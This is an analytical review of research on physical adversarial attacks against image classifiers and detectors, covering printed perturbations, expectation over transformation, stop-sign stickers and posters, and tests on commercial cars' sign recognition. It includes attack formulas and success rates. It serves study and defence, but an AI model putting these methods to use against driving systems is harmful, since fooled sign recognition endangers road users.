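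For each method and bound, the researchers picked 102 images at random, then repeated the experiment with 102 preselected images. An image qualified for preselection if the model labelled the original correctly and the altered file wrongly, with at least 80 per cent confidence in the wrong label and the correct one outside its top five guesses. The random images show how often an attack works on an arbitrary picture. The preselected ones represent an attacker who can choose the picture and check the attack on a computer before printing it.

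### Destruction rate

To measure the damage done by the printer and camera, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate. Let C(x, y) be 1 if the model gives picture x its correct label y, and 0 otherwise. For originals x, altered versions x′ and a transformation T, such as printing and photographing, the rate is

$$d=\frac{\sum_k C(x_k,y_k)\,\big[1-C(x'_k,y_k)\big]\,C\big(T(x'_k),y_k\big)}{\sum_k C(x_k,y_k)\,\big[1-C(x'_k,y_k)\big]}.$$

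The denominator is the number of pictures on which the digital attack worked, meaning the model classified the original correctly but misclassified the altered file. The numerator is how many of those the model classifies correctly again after the transformation.

Suppose an attacker alters ten pictures. The model labels eight of the originals correctly, and the attack fools it on six of those eight. After those six altered pictures are printed and photographed, the model labels two of them correctly, so the destruction rate is 2/6, or 33 per cent, and the other 67 per cent survive. The rate excludes the two pictures that the model mislabelled before the attack and the two on which the digital attack failed. An attack that rarely works even before printing can therefore have a low destruction rate and still do little harm.

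### Survival by method and bound

These are the destruction rates when only the model's first guess counts.

| Attack | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| One-step | preselected | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | preselected | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
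| Least-likely-class | random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely-class | preselected | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

Within each method, a larger bound mostly helped the attack survive. The one exception is the least-likely-class method on random images, which survived more often at ε = 2 than at ε = 4 or 8, but the samples are small enough that this could be chance. The overall pattern fits the view that, all else equal, a stronger version of the same attack lowers SSIM and survives more often.

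The comparison between methods is much less favourable to SSIM. On random images, printing and photographing destroyed 61.1 per cent of the one-step attacks at ε = 2 and 72.2 per cent of the least-likely-class attacks at ε = 16, although the second method could change each pixel value eight times as much.

Judging from the published accuracies, 61.1 per cent is probably 22 pictures out of 36, and 72.2 per cent is probably 52 out of 72. With samples that small, a gap of 11 points could easily be chance. The comparison is much more reliable for the preselected images, because each rate is based on nearly 100 pictures. Those rates were 49.5 per cent for the one-step attack at ε = 2 and 87.5 per cent for the least-likely-class attack at ε = 16.

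SSIM would almost certainly have ranked these two attacks in the wrong order. On the textured grey picture of the worked example, changing every pixel by 2 gives a score above 0.99. At ε = 16, the least-likely-class method takes twenty steps of 1. Even if those steps went up and down at random, a typical pixel would end 4 or 5 levels from its original value, for a score of about 0.98, and steps that follow a gradient probably move it further. So the files with the higher SSIM survived more often, which contradicts both the ranking reading and the threshold reading. These scores are estimates, but their order is hard to doubt.

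Printing also changed the ranking of the attacks. With random images at ε = 16, the least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest on the files but the weakest on the photographs. The model correctly labelled 1.0 per cent of that attack's files and 60.0 per cent of their photographs. For the one-step attack, the figures were 36.3 per cent for the files and 36.4 per cent for the photographs.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that this is because the iterative attacks produce subtler perturbations, which the printer and camera are more likely to destroy. This is plausible, since a lens blurs fine detail, but it is untested because they didn't measure how much of each perturbation was fine detail and how much was broad pattern.

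Far fewer attacks survive if success requires the correct label to drop out of the model's top five guesses, because photographing the image undoes the attack if it returns the label to any place in the top five. Under this definition, the destruction rate for preselected one-step images rises from 5.1 to 39.4 per cent at ε = 16, and from 49.5 to 91.9 per cent at ε = 2.

### Errors that the printer causes by itself

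The destruction rate counts every wrong label on a photograph as a surviving attack, but printing and photographing also cause errors on unaltered pictures. The model correctly labelled all of the preselected originals as files, yet only 77 to 96 per cent of their photographs, depending on the experiment.

For the weakest attacks, errors caused by printing and photographing account for all of the apparent survival. With the least-likely-class method at ε = 2, the model correctly classified 93.1 per cent of the altered photographs and 92.2 per cent of the clean ones. About 7 per cent of the attacks appeared to survive, which is no more than the error rate on clean photographs.

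A fairer measure is the gap in accuracy between clean and altered photographs. For preselected images, the gap was 39 points for the one-step attack at ε = 2 and 8 points for the least-likely-class attack at ε = 16, so the earlier comparison stands. For random images, the gap was about 11 points for both. The one-step attack survived at least as well, but it had fooled the model on far fewer files before printing. These two effects cancelled out, so an attacker who could not choose the image would have gained nothing by using the attack that survived better.

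The same correction applies to the main result. Kurakin and colleagues write that an adversary using the one-step attack at ε = 16 could expect the model to mislabel about two thirds of the photographs. That rate holds for the randomly chosen images, but the model also mislabelled a fifth of the clean photographs in that experiment.

### Why digital confidence could backfire

Preselection lowered the destruction rate of the one-step attack at every bound but raised it for the iterative attacks. The increase is surprising because preselection keeps only the attacks that worked convincingly on the file. At ε = 16, the destruction rate of the basic iterative method was 40.4 per cent for random images and 60.0 per cent for preselected ones.

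This surprised Kurakin and colleagues. They suggest that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through subtle co-adaptations between pixels, which photographing the image breaks. If so, selecting the most confident attacks favors those least likely to survive being photographed.

The clean photographs suggest another cause, which they don't discuss. In the one-step experiments, the preselected originals kept their correct label in 77 to 89 per cent of photographs, against 89 to 96 per cent in the iterative experiments. A weak attack can probably reach 80 per cent confidence only on pictures that the model already finds difficult, and photographing these can cause a misclassification with little help from the perturbation. An iterative attack can reach that confidence on nearly any picture, including those that the model recognises easily under all conditions. If so, part of the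 difference between the methods comes from the pictures rather than the perturbations. Both causes could contribute, and separating them would require printing the same pictures under every method.

Either way, a model's confidence in a wrong answer on the digital image is a poor guide to whether the image will still fool it after being printed and photographed. This casts doubt on predicting survival from the digital files, especially with SSIM, which, unlike confidence, doesn't take the model into account.

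### One distortion at a time

Printing and photographing combine many distortions, so Kurakin and colleagues also applied five of them separately in software. They used the same 1,000 images throughout and report the results at ε = 16.

| Distortion | Destruction rate |
|---|---|
| Brightness or contrast | below 5% for the one-step and basic iterative attacks, below 20% for the least-likely-class attack |
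| Blur, noise or JPEG compression | higher, reaching 80 to 90% in some cases for the iterative attacks |

The one-step attack again held up best and the least-likely-class attack worst, and no distortion destroyed every attack. Every method was tested on the same pictures, so the differences between methods can't come from the choice of images, as they partly could in the printed experiment. The losses probably come from a soft lens or heavy compression, which can ruin an attack, rather than from a dim room or a washed-out print, which do little harm. The tests leave out halftone dots, ink colours and slightly misplaced crops, so they don't cover every effect of printing and photographing.

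The distortions that lower SSIM sharply are roughly the ones that destroy attacks. In the boat photograph, SSIM fell far less after a brightness shift or contrast stretch than after dots, blur or JPEG compression. This would make SSIM more promising as a measure of the channel, found by comparing a file with its photograph, than as a measure of the attack. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments didn't use distortions of matching strength.

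*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) reports that compression can reverse small one-step perturbations but not larger ones, the same pattern as in the printed photographs. Adding JPG noise to the adversarial image without compressing it did not reverse the attack, so the extra noise alone can't explain the recovery. The paper leaves the cause open.

Graese and Rozsa reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Kurakin and colleagues in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, also from 2016. They simulated the small transformations an image undergoes when scanned or photographed and found that these negated the perturbations. Averaging the model's outputs over several crops also neutralised most of the attacks. For models that read text, they called adversarial examples "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

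Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of image tested. Software that reads text often converts each pixel to pure black or white first, and Graese and Rozsa found that this step almost completely neutralised the attacks. A dark pixel changed from 40 to 56, for example, still becomes black. Colour photographs don't have this protection. Even so, the 2016 photographs could support either conclusion, since the camera neutralised 12.5 per cent of one attack's images and 90.3 per cent of another's.

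### Repeats with other models

The result might not generalize, because it comes from one printer, one phone and one model, Inception v3, which is an old network. Kurakin and colleagues began to test this by showing a few prints to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app mislabelled an altered picture of a washing machine. This was a demonstration, and they did not report how many prints the app mislabelled.

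*Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (Jan, Messou and colleagues, 2019) also used Inception v3 and 102 images, but with a Canon inkjet printer and an iPhone 6s lined up with the centre of the print. Its baseline was an iterative attack aimed at the least-likely label, with a bound of 30, about twice the largest in the 2016 experiment. The attack worked on every digital file, but the model returned to the correct label for 69 per cent of the images once they were printed and photographed. This is close to the 72 per cent that Kurakin and colleagues found with random images at ε = 16. When Jan and colleagues raised the bound to 70, the figure was still 45 per cent. The model labelled 97 per cent of the clean photographs correctly.

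They also checked whether the model gave the label the attacker wanted. It never did at a bound of 30, and it did for about 1 per cent of the images at a bound of 70. The perturbation could still make the model give a wrong label after printing, but the attacker could almost never choose which one. The destruction rate does not show this, because it counts any wrong label as survival.

Later tests on other networks also found large losses after printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) tested six images on ResNet-50, a more recent ImageNet classifier. With ordinary attacks at ε = 16, the model recovered two of the six after printing. *AdvGen* (2023) tested 300 images on systems that distinguish live faces from reproductions. Projected gradient descent succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time on files and 36.4 per cent after printing.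 Printing may add some of the traces that such systems look for, so part of that drop could have little to do with the perturbation.

In the most informative repeat, *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six models to decide whether a voter had filled in the bubble next to a candidate's name. They used a self-tuning version of projected gradient descent to alter 500 images of empty bubbles so that each model would read them as filled. They printed the bubbles on a monochrome laser printer, scanned them at 200 dots per inch, and passed the scans through a network that removes printing noise. The attack did not account for this network, without which the models read fewer than 90 per cent of unaltered bubbles correctly.

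At bounds of 16 and above, the attack fooled every model on every file. The share of printed bubbles that a model classified correctly is therefore effectively the destruction rate.

| Model | Type | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | linear | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT | transformer | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins | transformer | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-20 | convolutional | 96.2% | 99.6% | 80.4% |
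| VGG-16 | convolutional | 100% | 100% | 81.2% |
| SimpleCNN | convolutional | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the same printer and scanner, the share of attacks that survived at ε = 16 ranged from all to none across models. A model's weakness to digital attacks didn't predict the result either. Twins and ResNet-20 were the easiest models to fool digitally, with almost every attack succeeding at ε = 4, yet most of the attacks on them failed after printing. CaiT and VGG-16 both resisted every digital attack at ε = 8, but at ε = 16 most printed attacks fooled CaiT and none fooled VGG-16.

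These results also weaken the view that, all else equal, stronger perturbations survive better, which had looked safe in 2016. Raising the bound from 16 to 64 made almost no difference for Twins, and ResNet-20 recovered more often at 32 than at 16. Mahmood and colleagues had not expected this and point out that their attack did not account for the noise from printing and scanning. A scanner can pick up more of a stronger perturbation and still miss the part that fools the model.

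One observation in their paper does support using similarity scores. Each model had its own perturbations, and at equal bounds those for the SVM and CaiT looked the noisiest to the researchers. The printed attacks also worked best on those two models. A score such as SSIM might have measured that difference, which ε could not, but the researchers didn't compute one.

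## A turtle and a stop sign: attacks built for changing views

Kurakin and colleagues photographed flat pages from roughly straight ahead. But in footage from a moving car, a road sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the frame, and its angle keeps changing. In July 2017, Jiajun Lu and three colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this movement makes altered signs nearly harmless. They reasoned that an alteration might fool the car's detector from one distance, but the detector would recognise the sign from most others, and the car could use the result from the majority of frames.

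They tested this with YOLO, a widely used object detector. They altered 100 close-cropped stop-sign photographs to make YOLO miss the signs, and 30 more to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier. Besides one-step and iterative attacks, they used L-BFGS, a search that generally changes the picture less. They chose unusually large perturbations, with ε = 51 for the one-step attack. They printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a webcam from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO on all the photographs. The table gives the share of altered signs that YOLO found, with the share of unaltered prints in brackets.

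| Attack built against | Method | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | One-step | 57% (65%) | 29% (28%) |
| YOLO | Iterative | 29% (65%) | 27% (28%) |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 34% (65%) | 33% (28%) |
| Classifier | One-step | 47% (67%) | 7% (30%) |
| Classifier | Iterative | 40% (67%) | 20% (30%) |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% (67%) | 34% (30%) |

From half a metre, the iterative attack on YOLO more than halved detection. From 1.5 metres it made almost no difference, but YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the attack had few detections left to prevent. The one-step images built against the classifier instead had their largest effect from farther away. Lu's group thought this was because those patterns were coarser. However, YOLO found 2 signs out of 30 instead of 9, so the result is only a hint that coarse patterns lose less of their effect with distance.

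The group also published destruction rates of 22 to 100 per cent, but these aren't comparable with the 2016 figures. The percentages only work out if the group divided by the number of unaltered prints that YOLO detected from the same distance, rather than by the number of successful digital attacks.

For a road test, the researchers fixed large printed signs to a real stop sign, one at a time, and drove towards it with the webcam on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and detected it as a stop sign in the rest. Otherwise, its results for altered and unaltered prints were similar.

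This is good evidence that attacks built for a single image rarely survive a change of distance. It can't show that all attacks would fail, because none of the three methods accounted for distance. The attack on YOLO was also inefficient, as Lu's group acknowledged, because it tried to suppress the detector's entire output and not just the stop sign. They left open whether an altered sign could work from most viewpoints.

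### Expectation over transformation

OpenAI responded with one picture of a cat that a classifier mislabelled at many scales and another that it mislabelled at many scales and orientations. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) judged in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that most people would miss the slight blurring of the fur in the first picture but would immediately see that someone had tampered with the second.

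Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, describe the general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). An ordinary attack looks for the picture that best fools the model as a file. EOT looks for the picture x′ that does best on average over many random views:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\log P\big(y^{*}\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\Big].$$

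Here t is one random view, such as a rotation combined with a change of lighting, and 𝔼 is the average over all the views the attacker allows. The first term rewards a high probability for the wrong label y* that the attacker wants. The second penalises visible change, with weight λ.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the attacker estimates it by sampling. At each step the program draws a batch of random views, renders the picture in each, and computes a gradient, which shows how every pixel of x′ should change to improve the result in that view. It averages the gradients, takes a small step in the average direction and draws new views. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views. Because rendering was slow, they reused up to 80 per cent of each batch, so at least 8 views in each new batch were new.

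The penalty d compares the altered and original pictures after the transformation, whereas an SSIM score for the two files compares them before it. The penalty is measured in a colour space designed so that distances roughly match perceived differences. Detail that the simulated camera blurs away therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, but it doesn't help the attack either. The penalty is based on what the model's camera receives, so a person standing closer than the camera might notice more of the alteration.

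A row of eight pixels can show why averaging favours broad patterns. The row wraps around into a ring, so nothing is lost at the ends. A linear model scores the wrong label by multiplying the change in each pixel by that pixel's weight and adding the results. The weights, in order, are 4, −2, 4, −2, 2, −4, 2, −4. They combine a strong alternation from pixel to pixel (±3) with a weak broad pattern (+1 on the left half and −1 on the right).

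With ε = 8, an ordinary one-step attack shifts each pixel by 8 in the direction of its weight's sign, so it raises and lowers alternate pixels. This adds 8 × 24 = 192 points if the camera lines up exactly with the print. If the image shifts one pixel to the right, every change falls on a weight of the opposite sign, and the attack subtracts 192 points instead.

EOT averages the gradients for the two positions. For the first pixel, the average of 4 and −2 is 1, and for the whole row the averages are 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, −1, 0. The alternation cancels out, leaving the broad pattern. Raising the first three pixels by 8 and lowering the fifth, sixth and seventh by 8 adds 48 points in either position.

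| Pattern, ε = 8 | Camera lined up | One pixel off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | +192 | −192 | 0 |
| Broad | +48 | +48 | +48 |

An attack that works from both camera positions needs a larger change to the image here. Suppose the wrong label needs 100 points. The alternating pattern reaches 100 with ε = 5, but only when the camera is aligned. The broad pattern reaches it in both positions but needs ε = 17. If each pattern were repeated down every row of the textured grey picture from the SSIM example, SSIM would be about 0.97 for the alternating pattern and 0.80 for the broad one. A smaller change would fool a model with larger weights on broad patterns, so the drop in SSIM depends on the model as well as on the range of views.

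Athalye and colleagues observed the same trade-off. They report that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, so surviving rotation alone takes a smaller perturbation than surviving rotation, shifts and changes of scale together.

### The turtle and the baseball

They first tested flat pictures in software. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each to be mistaken for a randomly chosen wrong label, and tested each result in 1,000 random views, including rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way. Inception v3 gave the chosen label in 96.4 per cent of views on average. They then altered the surface colours of ten digital 3D models, with 20 wrong labels for each, and allowed any rotation. The average fell to 83.4 per cent, and the average perturbation was about a hundred times larger by their colour measure. The objects and optimisation settings also differed, so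 the wider range of views may not explain the whole increase in perturbation.

For the physical test, they made a turtle and a baseball on a colour 3D printer. The simulated views also included camera noise, lighting from half to double strength, and errors in each colour channel, because colours varied between prints. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

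| Object | Label the attacker wanted | Photographs with that label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | rifle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | espresso | 59 | 31 | 10 |

Inception v3 correctly labelled the unaltered prints every time, so printing and photographing alone don't explain these errors. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the intended one, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. These results are much stronger evidence than the 2016 photographs, because the attacker chose the label and it held from many angles. But they cover only two objects, and people chose the viewpoints by hand. The optimisation allowed every rotation but varied the camera's distance by only a fifth, so the results don't fully answer an objection about approaching cars.

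Athalye and colleagues write that many of their altered images are imperceptibly different from the originals and that others show noticeable changes, but they didn't test this on viewers. They required that people could still recognise the object. They expected that a more accurate printer, or a more detailed model of its colours, would have let them use a smaller change. Other researchers later trained networks to imitate the printer.

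### Posters and stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked full-size road signs with a method they call Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It minimises

$$\lambda\,\lVert M\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}(M\delta)+\mathbb{E}_i\Big[J\big(f(x_i+A_i(M\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)\Big].$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The x_i are pictures of the sign under different conditions, and A_i rotates and scales the perturbation to match each one. J is the loss for the wrong label the attacker wants, and the last term averages it over views, as in EOT. Unlike in EOT, many of the pictures were taken with a real camera at different distances and angles, because Eykholt and colleagues thought that purely simulated views could miss physical effects.

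M is the mask, a grid of ones where the perturbation may go and zeros elsewhere. It confines the perturbation to the sign, since an attacker can't alter the background. To decide where to place stickers, the researchers first optimised over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, to find where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then drew a mask over those areas and optimised again inside it.

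The non-printability score (NPS) comes from the earlier attack with printed glasses frames. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies the distances to all the colours the printer can produce, then adds up these products. Suppose a printer can make three greys, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A perturbation colour of 0.5 contributes 0, because one distance is zero. A colour of 0.95 contributes 0.75 × 0.45 × 0.15, or about 0.05. Minimising the score therefore moves the perturbation towards printable colours, but the score doesn't account for halftone dots or blur.

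The posters covered the whole face of a sign with faint changes that made it look faded or weathered. The black and white stickers covered only parts of a real stop sign and looked like either graffiti reading LOVE and HATE or abstract blocks. For the stationary test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, they filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 miles an hour, then classified every tenth frame. They included only views in which the classifier got the clean sign right, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the intended wrong label.

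| Change | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint poster, stop sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Faint poster, right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | 73% | not reported |
| Graffiti stickers, stop sign | LISA-CNN | 67% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers, stop sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers, stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The researchers built both classifiers themselves, one for American signs and one mainly for German signs. The graffiti attack failed only at 10 feet or closer, so greater distance didn't always weaken it.

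Even the faint poster had a coarse perturbation. The classifiers shrank each sign to 32 by 32 pixels, and the perturbation had the same resolution. On a stop sign 76 centimetres across, each of its pixels was more than 2 centimetres wide, which probably helped it survive printing and photographing. A classifier with a higher-resolution input would let an attacker use finer patterns, but printing and photographing could erase more of them.

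Eykholt and colleagues describe their changes as visible but inconspicuous. They argue that people expect graffiti on road signs and ignore it, so the stickers "hide in the human psyche". This is plausible for vandalism in general, but they didn't test their signs on people. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls the signs "far from subtle" and points out that an attacker could more easily cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it down.

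### From classifiers to detectors

The stop-sign results also did not fully answer the original objection. The researchers had cropped each frame to the sign by hand before classifying it, but a car must locate the sign automatically. When Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos, both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

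They argued that cropping tightly and resizing to a standard shape removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which would make an attack look more robust to movement than it is. A detector's own boxes are also imprecise, so the pattern keeps shifting within them. Tight cropping explains some of the abstract stickers' success but not most of it. When Eykholt and colleagues later tried looser, partly random crops, the stickers still produced the intended label 70 per cent of the time on one classifier and 60 per cent on the other.

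In December 2017 the critics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, reported an attack that did fool both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They found that it worked across video sequences and on physical objects, but needed large perturbations. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) extended RP2 to stop YOLO v2 from detecting signs in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They added random changes of position, size and perspective to the optimisation, and replaced the penalty on perturbation size with one on differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth perturbations.

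| Change | Detector | Indoors, frames fooled | Outdoors, frames fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| Poster built for YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The attack worked at distances up to 30 feet, which disproved the strong claim that detectors were safe because they move. But it was less successful outdoors and on a second detector, so the original concern about changing conditions was reasonable.

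### Does the change have to be visible?

Most of the evidence suggests that attacks built for a wider range of views make larger changes. Eykholt's group say the perturbations for detectors were large enough for people to see. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on stop-sign detection, calls its perturbations overt and says people would probably notice them. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) says such changes are visible because a camera has to register them and because plain, uniform signs offer nowhere to hide them. The second reason is about road signs rather than robustness, since the same perturbation could be much harder to notice on a patterned shirt.

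By contrast, many of the flat pictures that Athalye and colleagues made looked unchanged to them and worked in nearly all the simulated views. But the simulation left out halftone, blur and large changes of scale. Including them would probably have required stronger patterns, though how much stronger would have to be measured.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), researchers placed a rotating display with infrared lights in front of real traffic signs. At distances of 5 to 20 metres, two classifiers misread a 30 km/h sign in most test cases, with labels such as "no vehicles". With the lights off, both read the sign correctly at every distance. People could presumably see the device but not its light, which the camera recorded. To survive a change of view, a pattern must still register on the camera. With ordinary ink, a visible change that does this is usually easier to find, but none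 of these experiments shows that the change has to be visible.

To settle the question for printed attacks, someone would have to print one attack at several strengths, photograph every version from the same viewpoints and ask people which ones they notice. None of the turtle and stop-sign papers includes such a test or reports SSIM.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

Researchers can inspect a research detector but not a car's sealed sign-recognition system, which may also combine many frames. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a 2025 security conference, reports tests of four popular car models. (Ningfei Wang, who led this work, is not the Wang who designed SSIM.) The researchers rebuilt RP2 and two later sticker attacks, each against two research detectors, and drove past the stickered signs at 5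 miles an hour on a car park roof. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three. Both involved the stop sign and the same car, and one used the RP2 attack. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent when attacks built on one research model were tried on another. Three runs per combination are too few to rule out occasional successes, and a rebuilt attack may be weaker than the original.

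Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains much of the gap. They showed three of the cars a sign for a second or more, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on, and the cars still responded as if it were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must work whenever the car could detect the sign, but a fake sign has to be detected only once. If both kinds of attack have an 80 per cent chance of working on each of five independent stretches of road, the chance of hiding a sign throughout is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, but the chance that a fake sign is detected at least once is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9 per cent.

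They then printed RP2 again and measured how often it hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 at each distance.

| Distance | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the sign was hidden | 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% |

The average is 56.8 per cent, close to the 2018 outdoor result. After allowing for memory and averaging over a range of speeds and reading times, they estimate that the attack would hide the sign for a whole approach only 6.6 per cent of the time. This estimate makes the simplifying assumption that each stretch is independent. Memory can't be the full explanation, because all six attacks on the fourth car failed even though it showed no sign of memory. Those attacks probably didn't transfer to its detector.

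Fake signs have worked better, as expected from the memory argument. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that cars, but not most people, mistake for road signs. They printed these as posters 60 centimetres square. In outdoor tests on a research detector, the attack worked in 83.3 per cent of frames overall, though the fake stop sign worked in only 47.8 per cent at night. They then drove two commercial vehicles past the posters ten times in each scenario, and the cars displayed the fake sign in 97 per cent of runs.

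These posters were fully visible. Of 121 people surveyed, 21 per cent took the picture for a real sign and 41 per cent thought it was likely to appear in daily life. SSIM doesn't apply here because a newly generated picture has no unaltered original to compare it with.

Tests from August 2026 show that the old sticker design still affects current research models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested two RP2 bars, covering about 19 per cent of the surface, on a real speed-limit sign photographed from four distances between 76 and 458 centimetres. Four ordinary classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, while versions trained with the paper's defence did so in 12. Sixteen results from four photographs are too few for a reliable rate, and the farthest photograph was taken from under 5 metres, where a real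 car would already be passing the sign.

*AdROD* (2026) tested a printed patch on a stop sign over a longer approach, with a vehicle-mounted camera starting 20 metres away. In a separate trial at 20 kilometres an hour, the camera had a wider field of view, which made the sign smaller in the frame. The researchers re-optimised the patch for two image sizes, because even an attack built for changing views is designed for a particular range of them.

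## Faint perturbations optimised through a real printer

Expectation over transformation depends on how well the attacker can simulate real views, and printers are hard to simulate. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) used a real printer instead. They printed the altered picture, photographed the print with a phone, used the photograph to decide how to alter the picture next, and printed it again. For comparison, they ran ordinary attacks with the same epsilon bound, which is the small maximum amount each pixel can change. The difference between the two kinds of attack was therefore whether the optimisation used photographs of the print. The stop-sign studies can't isolate the effect of this feedback, because their perturbations were larger as well as better adapted to the camera.

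### Getting a gradient through a sheet of paper

An iterative attack needs to know how each pixel in the file affects the model's loss. The model can show how each pixel in the photograph affects the loss, but nobody has an exact formula for how each pixel in the file affects the photograph. The straight-through estimator ignores that gap. It takes the gradient at the photograph and applies it to the file as if the printer and camera had changed nothing:

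$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z L(\theta,z,y)\big)\Big),\qquad z=T(x+\delta).$$

T is the real process of printing, photographing and cropping, z is the photograph that the model receives, and α is the step size. Clipping keeps every change within ε. The attack computes the loss on a real photograph and approximates only how the gradient passes from the photograph back to the file. An ordinary iterative attack uses the same formula with z = x + δ, the file itself.

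For some distortions, the approximation does not harm the attack. A tone curve, for instance, can enlarge a change in a shadow and shrink it in a highlight. The estimator does not account for this scaling, but the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which is correct in both places.

Blur is a counterexample to Xu and colleagues' further claim that the sign is always accurate. The row of eight pixels from the discussion of EOT has weights 4, −2, 4, −2, 2, −4, 2, −4. With ε = 8, the straight-through attack follows the signs of the weights and raises and lowers alternate pixels. If a soft lens averages each pixel with its right-hand neighbour, the whole pattern disappears and the attack gains nothing. Correctly passing the gradient back through the blur gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, −1, and moving the pixels 8 steps in those directions adds 48 points.

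That example is unusually harsh, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack would repeat the same bad update after every photograph. A deep network's gradient depends on the input picture, so the next photograph may produce a more useful one. Misaligned crops are a more practical worry, because if the crop is one pixel off, the attack applies each gradient value to the wrong pixel.

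There is also some experimental reason for doubt. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks on the processing inside cameras, using a neural network that imitates it. The network's output looked much like the real output, but attacks that followed its gradients often failed, especially those aimed at one particular camera. Retraining the network on real outputs for slightly altered copies of the pictures to be attacked made the attacks succeed more often. The paper did not test the straight-through estimator or use a printer. Still, if an imitation that looks right can give poor gradients, the straight-through estimator, which treats the whole channel as if it did nothing, could easily do so too, and only an experiment can show whether it works well enough.

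### Six pictures and 113 printouts

Xu's group followed the set-up that Kurakin and colleagues used for printed photographs in 2016. The group attacked the classifier ResNet-50 with six ImageNet pictures, printed on a colour laser printer and photographed with a phone. Each step of an iterative attack needs a new print and photograph, which helps explain why they used only six pictures. The experiment took 113 printouts.

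ResNet-50 classified five of the six unaltered pictures correctly. With ordinary iterative attacks at ε = 4, it still classified three of the six photographs correctly. With the straight-through estimator at the same bound, it classified none correctly.

Raising the bound helped the ordinary attacks less than optimising through the printer did. At ε = 16, which allows four times as much change, the model was still right on two of the six photographs. At ε = 2 the results were weak even with the printer in the loop, possibly because changes of 2 steps often disappear in the halftone.

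These results are a problem for using SSIM to predict which examples survive printing. On the textured grey picture of the worked example, a pattern limited to 4 steps can hardly score below 0.98, however the attacker found it. Both attacks at ε = 4 would therefore score in the same narrow range, even though their results after printing differed. An ordinary attack that used all 16 steps could score as low as 0.77, and it would still have fooled the model on fewer photographs than the straight-through attack did.

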